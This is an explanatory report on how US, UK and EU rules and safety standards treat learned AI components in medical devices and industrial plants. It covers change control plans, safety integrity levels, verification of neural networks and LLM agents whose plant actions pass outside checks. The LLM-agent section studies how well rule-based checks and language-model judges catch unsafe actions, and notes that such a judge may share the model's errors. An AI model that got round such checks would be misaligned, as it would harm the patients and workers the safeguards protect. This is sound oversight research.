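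Makers generally need to file a new submission with the FDA for each significant change to a device, whichever authorisation route the device took. A predetermined change control plan lets them get some changes authorised in advance instead (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

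For example, a program might warn staff that an adult in intensive care is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Its maker expects to retrain it on newer records, and could propose this plan:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| What may change | The network's adjustable numbers. The inputs, users and purpose stay the same. |
| How the maker tests each change | On 1,000 new cases kept out of training. The program must catch at least 80% of all cases and at least 75% among patients over 75, without more false alarms than the cleared version. |
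| What the effects may be | The new version may do worse in hospitals with unusual patients. The maker checks results by hospital and can restore the old version. |

If hospitals begin admitting older patients, the maker can retrain the program on those patients' records. If the new version catches 84% of cases and passes the other tests, the change is within the plan, and the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The maker would have to keep the old version if the new one caught only 78%.

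If the maker wants the same program to set the rate of the vasopressor pump, it needs a new submission, even if the network itself is unchanged. This use is outside the plan because the purpose has changed, no clinician can catch an error before it affects the patient, and a test that counts missed warnings gives no evidence about doses. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding such cases.

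If an update plan lets each version detect 2 percentage points fewer cases than the version before, the system could lose 10 points over five updates and still comply with the plan. Comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared prevents this. A plan should also limit how many versions the maker may test, because with enough attempts a weak one may pass by luck.

### When advice is not a medical device

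Some advisory software needs no clearance. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A pump that adjusts its own dose can't qualify, because it acts instead of advising.

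The last condition concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, which they may not do in practice. In the simulated intensive care ward, doctors did not look at the AI's explanations more when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A product could therefore meet the condition even if doctors rarely use its explanations.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. Previously, it generally treated software as a device if the software gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it doesn't define, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Several doses are usually defensible for sepsis, so a system like the AI Clinician probably wouldn't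 benefit from the change.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the revision is not a fundamental shift, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without public comment. The revision's effect will depend largely on how broadly makers interpret "clinically appropriate", since they will usually be the first to decide whether their product qualifies.

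### The United Kingdom's 44 recommendations

In the UK, some AI products get very little outside scrutiny before use. Many makers place their own products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and only have to register them, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Other products are not medical devices. The MHRA says these include some ambient voice tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

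On 10 September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA published 44 recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). It concluded that oversight should continue throughout a product's life, and that hospitals, professionals and regulators should share responsibility with the maker. These are among the recommendations that matter most for monitoring and for hospitals, with the numbers that Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* gives:

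| No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 6 | Introduce change control plans, including for devices that adapt in use |
| 18 | Provide clear ways to report and share information about performance and safety |
| 28 | State in contracts whether the maker or the hospital provides each risk control |
| 30 | Give hospitals national guidance on preparing for AI, and a way to learn from one another |
| 33 | Have healthcare providers train their staff to use AI |
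| 37 | Give the public clear information about safety concerns |

The commission also recommends more regular performance reports, a process for makers to report declining performance, and fines for makers that break the law. It wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme already covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, so telling them could bring in more reports.

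Recommendation 28 would give hospitals a reason to discuss monitoring before they buy a system. If the contract for a dosing adviser states that the maker checks accuracy every month, it also has to specify how the hospital will give the maker data on patients' outcomes. Otherwise, each side could reasonably blame the other if accuracy declines and nobody notices.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA plans to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026. The MHRA also plans, by spring 2027, to consult on which software counts as a device and how to classify it, and to publish a full timetable for the reforms. The Health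 Bill would allow a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

### The European Union's two routes to "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that an outside body must assess, or a safety component of such a product. This covers most AI medical devices used for diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including use as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

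Chemical plants are not on that list. If the Yokkaichi column were in Europe, its controller would be high-risk only if it came under the rules for a regulated product. Laws on industrial accidents would still apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system intended only to improve efficiency may therefore still count if its failure would be dangerous. Paul, Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* accordingly advises makers of AI in regulated products to guard against realistic failures.

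Suppose a water company uses a learned controller to keep a town's tank at a steady level. A wrong command could make the tank overflow, even though preventing overflows isn't the controller's purpose. A float switch would normally stop the overflow, but the Act's definition doesn't make clear whether that takes the controller out of the high-risk category. If it does, a company could avoid the Act's duties by adding a good interlock, such as this switch. That would be a sensible incentive as long as somebody maintains the interlock.

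Medical devices have to meet both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the Act's requirements because the device rules already give equal or better protection. The Commission can limit many of the maker's duties, but not the maker's duty to monitor the system after sale or the hospital's duties as a user.

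Under the amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which already requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
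| AI Act duties for high-risk medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The machinery date comes from AREA (2026), a European trade association for refrigeration and air conditioning, and the other dates come from the amendment.

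The Act treats changes much as the FDA does. If the maker specifies a change in advance and the first assessment covers it, that change doesn't trigger a new assessment. But the transition to the new rules could discourage updates. A maker that first sells a dosing adviser in July 2028 may keep selling the same model without meeting the new high-risk duties, as long as its design stays unchanged. A significant change would make all those duties apply at once, so the maker might delay an improvement that would make the system safer.

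### Who must act when performance falls

Under all three systems, the maker has the main duty to correct a faulty medical device. The systems differ more in what they require of the hospital.

| | Maker | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and corrects the device | Reports deaths and serious injuries | Can order a recall |
| UK | Monitors the device after sale and reports serious incidents | Manages the risks of its own use under DCB0160, and can report problems through Yellow Card | Can order a recall |
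| EU, from August 2028 | Monitors the device, corrects it and reports serious incidents | Monitors its use, warns the maker of risks and suspends use if necessary | Can require correction or withdrawal |

American rules mainly require reports of specific events, such as deaths and injuries. If a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, staff may not connect any particular death or injury with the software, so they may have nothing to report. The European duty to monitor is better suited to gradual decline, but a hospital can meet it only if it records patient outcomes and has enough cases to detect a decline.

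In Europe, a plant's duties will depend on the type of equipment. From December 2027, an electricity company using a high-risk safety component will have to monitor it and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. For machinery, the requirements that the Commission must copy from the AI Act cover the maker's quality management, monitoring and incident reports, but not the user's duties. A factory will therefore have to rely on ordinary workplace safety law to decide when to switch off a learned component.

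In the US and UK, no regulator approves industrial controllers the way the FDA clears medical devices. The plant's owner is responsible for running the process safely. US rules for highly hazardous chemicals require employers to review changes to a process before making them, and a cautious owner would treat retraining the controller as such a change. A plant that trains its own controller also has to do the work that a manufacturer would otherwise do.

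Legal responsibility for injuries is less settled. A UK taskforce of lawyers and judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so only people and organisations can be liable. Between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group told the commission that the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. Shared responsibility could make this worse if nobody is given a specific task.

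### Overlapping rules and thin evidence

Companies complain that they have to prove the same thing several times. The technology trade body techUK asked for clearer coordination between regulators and warned that fragmented liability creates a climate of fear. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, told the European Commission that its draft guidelines could leave the law uncertain for devices that combine fixed rules with AI. One example is an insulin pump with a conventional controller and a learned meal detector.

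The EU's amendment partly addresses the complaint about duplicate requirements by letting makers combine some assessments and directing the Commission to limit duplication. But the AI Act also covers problems such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, which a general device assessment may cover less fully. A second assessment improves safety only if it tests for hazards the first one missed.

Critics say regulators ask for too little evidence before a product reaches patients. HTN reports that 61% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient, and 65% wanted more surveillance after sale. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public or the profession. But the recall records and the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model support their concern.

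Regulators could address both complaints by removing duplicate paperwork and asking for better trials. The commission's proposal for staged authorisation is harder to reconcile with the critics' view, because it would let selected hospitals use a product under extra controls while the maker gathers the remaining evidence. Some patients would receive a less thoroughly tested product, but far fewer than if every hospital adopted it at once. Suppose a system seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and each hospital uses it on 300 patients a month. In two months it would harm about 3 patients at five hospitals, or about 90 at 150 hospitals. The five hospitals would have to investigate each injury closely, because three injuries among 3,000 very ill patients are easy to mistake for effects of the illness.

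## Can a learned component be trusted with a safety function itself?

Most learned controllers in use are meant to improve how a process runs, while separate safeguards prevent accidents. If the policy at Yokkaichi chooses bad valve settings, the plant wastes steam or spoils some product, and separate alarms and interlocks keep the column from becoming dangerous. Those interlocks perform safety functions, which are meant to bring the plant to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a specific danger arises. In a hospital, a dosing algorithm optimizes the dose, while a hard limit on the pump's rate prevents a gross overdose.

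A safety function needs different evidence from a controller. A controller acts all day, so its owner can measure its average performance, and many faults soon become visible. A safety function may not be needed for years, and a fault can stay hidden until then, as it did in the high-level switch at Buncefield. Average accuracy also means little for such rare events. If a petrol tank is in danger of overflowing for one hour a year, a program that always reports "no danger" is right 99.99% of the time.

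### When layers share a weakness

Plants rarely depend on a single safeguard. Engineers arrange several layers of protection, each able to stop the accident by itself, and estimate the remaining risk by multiplying:

accident frequency = F × P₁ × P₂

Here F is how often an initiating event starts the sequence, and each P is the probability that a layer fails when it is needed. Suppose the controller begins to overfill the tank from the first section once a year. An operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to stop the filling one time in 10, and the float switch fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. If a badly trained controller begins to overfill it ten times a year, the tank overflows once in 100 years, so a controller affects safety even if it has no safety function.

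The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm uses the same gauge as the controller, and one overfilling in ten starts because that gauge freezes. The alarm can't sound in those cases, so the sum becomes

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019

or one overflow in about 530 years. If the owner then replaces the float switch with a program that reads the same gauge, a frozen gauge defeats every layer:

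0.1 × 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1009

The tank now overflows about once every ten years, a hundred times as often as in the first calculation, although no part has become less reliable.

Layers can also fail together if they were trained on the same simulator. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown each have their own sensor, but a neural network trained on the controller's simulator has replaced the float switch. In tests the network misses one dangerous rise in 100, as the switch did. But one in five of the controller's failures occurs in conditions that the simulator got wrong, and the network misses half of those. Its overall probability of missing a controller failure is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108, and the tank overflows about once in 93 years instead of once in 1,000. Training the two networks on different data should help, but testers would need many examples of controller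 failures to measure how much.

Automated insulin delivery systems are usually designed to use the same glucose sensor for both the dosing algorithm and the protection that suspends insulin when glucose is low. If the sensor reads too high, the algorithm may give too much insulin and the protection may not suspend it. The layers that don't depend on the sensor are a fixed maximum dose and a person who notices symptoms of low glucose or checks with a finger-prick test.

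### What a safety integrity level requires

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. An owner decides how often the company can accept an accident, then calculates how reliable the safety function must be. Without its float switch, the tank in the first calculation would overflow once in ten years. If the owner accepts one overflow in 5,000 years, the switch may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

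The standard sets one scale for functions that work continuously or often, and another for those that a plant needs no more than once a year. By the rule of three, this is how much failure-free testing would support each limit with 95% confidence:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous) | Failure-free hours needed | Failures per demand (occasional) | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
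| 1 | Under 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | Under 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | Under 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) | Under 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | Under 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | Under 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) | Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The figures for occasional demands look achievable, but 300 successful tests support SIL 2 only if they represent future emergencies. Engineers can test a float switch by lifting the float, which is almost exactly what rising petrol would do. A network that reads 50 measurements is harder to test because a dangerous level could occur with countless combinations of flows, temperatures and faults, and plants have few past emergencies to base tests on.

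The limit also covers the whole function, from sensor to valve. If the sensor in a SIL 2 function fails once in 400 demands and the valve fails once in 200, together they use up three quarters of the limit. A neural network between them can then fail at most once in 400 demands. Supporting that claim would take about 1,200 demands without a failure.

Other industries start from less strict limits on failure rates. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report on a planned international standard for AI in cars, quotes the researcher Li Bo, who says the limit for autonomous driving is one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which developers must then divide among the AI subsystems. If these are dangerous failures, this limit is ten times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

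IEC 61511 also does not let an owner assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless engineers built it to the standard. Four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi support a claimed rate no lower than one failure in about 12,000 hours. An owner who relied on operating experience alone would therefore have to enter a higher F for a learned controller and compensate with better protection.

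### How the standards sort learned systems

Developers don't test ordinary safety software by running it for 3,400 years either. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same failure every time, so IEC 61508 relies heavily on how developers work. They write a specification, review the design and trace each test to a requirement, using stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so much of that behaviour has no written requirement to trace a test to.

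ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, addressed this problem in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It gives information and sets no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to this report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it outright. It offers a way to sort AI systems, first by use:

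| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that shuts the inlet valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network that checks whether the float switch is sticking |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the shutdown program |
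| B2 | Helps develop a safety system, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that makes the switch trip more or less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | An isolated program that forecasts petrol sales |

The second question is how far existing methods can assure the technology. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, developers can identify extra requirements and tests to fill the gaps in those standards. In Class III, nobody knows a suitable set of methods. One product can contain components from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the network itself more likely belongs to Class II or III.

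For Class III technology, TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods at any level from A1 to C. Level C includes many learned controllers that have no safety function. The scheme also assumes that systems at those levels stop learning before use, so the networks that Luo and colleagues retrained daily would fit only at level D, where no failure could affect a safety function.

The line between Classes II and III depends largely on whether developers can specify what the network must do and then check that it does so. "Shut the valve at every level above 3.6 metres" is a clear requirement, so a small network for that job might qualify for Class II. "Recognise a gas leak on camera" is much harder to specify.

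A more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for developers to use with existing functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes guidance in Part 2 and general material on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Part 3 gives examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the series is finished, a developer who wants to put a network in a safety function has to persuade an assessor case by case.

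### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification could supply some of the missing evidence. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a given range, which testing can't do. Take a network of two artificial neurons that opens the tank's valve only when a score s is positive. With the level x in metres,

s = max(0, x − 3) − max(0, x − 2) + 0.7

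The owner wants proof that the valve stays shut at every level from 3.6 to 4 metres. Over that range, the first neuron gives a value between 0.6 and 1.0, and the second between 1.6 and 2.0. Combining the worst cases gives a score of at most 1.0 − 1.6 + 0.7 = 0.1, which would open the valve. But the two worst cases can't occur together, because the first neuron gives 1.0 only at 4 metres and the second gives 1.6 only at 3.6 metres. The verifier therefore splits the range at 3.8 metres and repeats the calculation. The bound in each half is −0.1, which completes the proof. A large network can need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

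An annual competition tests what these methods can verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These figures aren't a success rate for networks in general, because the competing teams voted on which sets of problems to include, and some contributors had removed easy problems from their sets.

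The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the properties to be verified varied as widely. The smallest networks encode logic puzzles with known answers, which can expose mistakes by the verifiers. One set of problems, with a 275-parameter network, concerns the stability of a drone's controller within a certain region. Another set, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters per network, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. Each of these networks combines a safety certificate, which resembles a barrier function, with a model of the process and its controller. The verifier has to show that the certificate works in every state within fixed bounds. A safety function needs this kind of proof, though the proof covers the modelled process and not the real one.

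The problems for the photograph-classifying network with 138 million parameters concern only small changes to the pixels of particular pictures. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the task is to prove that the network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof doesn't show that the network will recognise the object from across the room.

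Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but involves a trade-off. One such network classified 83.5% of small colour images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under tiny changes in brightness. Researchers studying a controller that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft replaced the camera with a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's position. This allows a proof about position, but the proof covers only the pictures the second network can generate.

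Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. The AI programming tool Claude Code and human developers wrote the runner-up in two months, and the resulting verifier settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would let an assessor accept a result without trusting the verifier that found it.

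### Language models in the control room

Language models are far too large for proofs of this kind about their overall behaviour. In joint guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that it can produce plausible but false information.

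They are less strict about other uses. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, partly because of delays. CISA also wants owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing legal duties. The closed-loop controllers at Yokkaichi and in data centres don't break any rule in it, though their owners would have to justify letting them act without a person's approval.

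Researchers are testing language models in jobs that operators do when equipment fails. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the model as a planner whose every action must pass an outside check before it reaches the plant. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several such checks on a simulated acetone plant with eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks that the model can't override.

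When something goes wrong, a statistical monitor detects the change, and other software suggests a cause and looks up the equipment involved. The language model then proposes an action, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed. Depending on the version, the action either goes ahead without further validation or must first pass a check by another language model, a simulation, or fixed rules about what the model may do in that situation. A fifth version combines the rules with a prediction of the action's consequences.

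Without any agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models, agent versions with validation reduced this to between five and eight stops and recovered $209,000–265,000 of a simulated loss of $399,000. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, no single action that the researchers evaluated could have prevented a stop, so five stops may be close to the best possible.

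The choice of check mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Across 20 scenarios, it had 13 stops without validation, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with a language-model judge. The difference between 13 and 15 could easily be chance, but the judge didn't provide the protection that the rules did. Two language models may also make similar mistakes, which would make the judge a poor independent layer.

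These results concern production more than safety. A plant stop usually means that an interlock has worked, and the agent helps by recovering the plant before the interlock has to act. Fewer trips do reduce the demand on the safety system, an indirect benefit of the level C kind. But the simulated interlocks read the true state of the process even when the agent's sensors are wrong, so the experiment doesn't cover the case where both depend on the same faulty gauge. Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the model decided what to do, and checked its actions with a simulation that matched the plant exactly.

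All four language models were small, and stronger ones would probably diagnose more faults, but that wouldn't necessarily justify giving them a safety function. Alhazmi's fixed table of rules prevented shutdowns as well as a stronger model did, and engineers can check such a table line by line.

### Hazards that no float switch can detect

The best argument for a learned safety function is that some dangers have no simple limit to measure. A float switch can detect when petrol reaches a level of 3.6 metres, but not a thin spray from a cracked pipe on the other side of the site. A camera with a trained network might detect the spray, or a person standing in the path of a machine. On a ward, a patient can be deteriorating while every measurement is still within its normal range. If the alternative is no protection, even an unreliable detector may prevent harm.

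TR 5469 leaves open the possibility of using a learned component for a safety function. It describes how AI could provide new ways to reduce risk, and level C includes techniques that clearly add protection but whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. CISA also expects that operators can move software safety thresholds from fixed settings towards detecting more complicated faults as their processes mature.

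Suppose leaks would cause a fire once every 100 years, and a camera system catches 80% of leaks in time to prevent one. The system would cut fires to one every 500 years, although it misses too many leaks to reach SIL 1. The owner can install it as an extra layer, claim no credit for it in the safety calculation, and still make the site safer.

False alarms limit what such a detector may do. If it checks the picture every second, it makes about 31.5 million checks a year. With one false alarm per million checks and independent errors, it would shut the plant down more than 30 times a year. Shutdowns and restarts carry their own dangers, and staff would soon want to disable the system. Requiring the detector to report a leak for several seconds in a row, or a gas sensor to confirm it, would reduce false shutdowns but delay or miss some necessary ones. Warning an operator first is less disruptive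 when a leak develops slowly, but an operator would respond too late if an explosion could follow within seconds.

The owner may also want to drop an older layer once the detector seems to work, but this can leave the plant less safe than it was before it had the detector. Suppose inspectors catch half of the leaks in time, the camera catches 80%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss only 10%. The camera alone misses 20%, which is still better than the 50% that inspectors miss alone. But if new pipework blocks part of the view and the camera's catch rate falls to 40% before anybody notices, the plant misses 60% of leaks without the inspectors, compared with 30% if it had kept them and 50% before it bought the camera.
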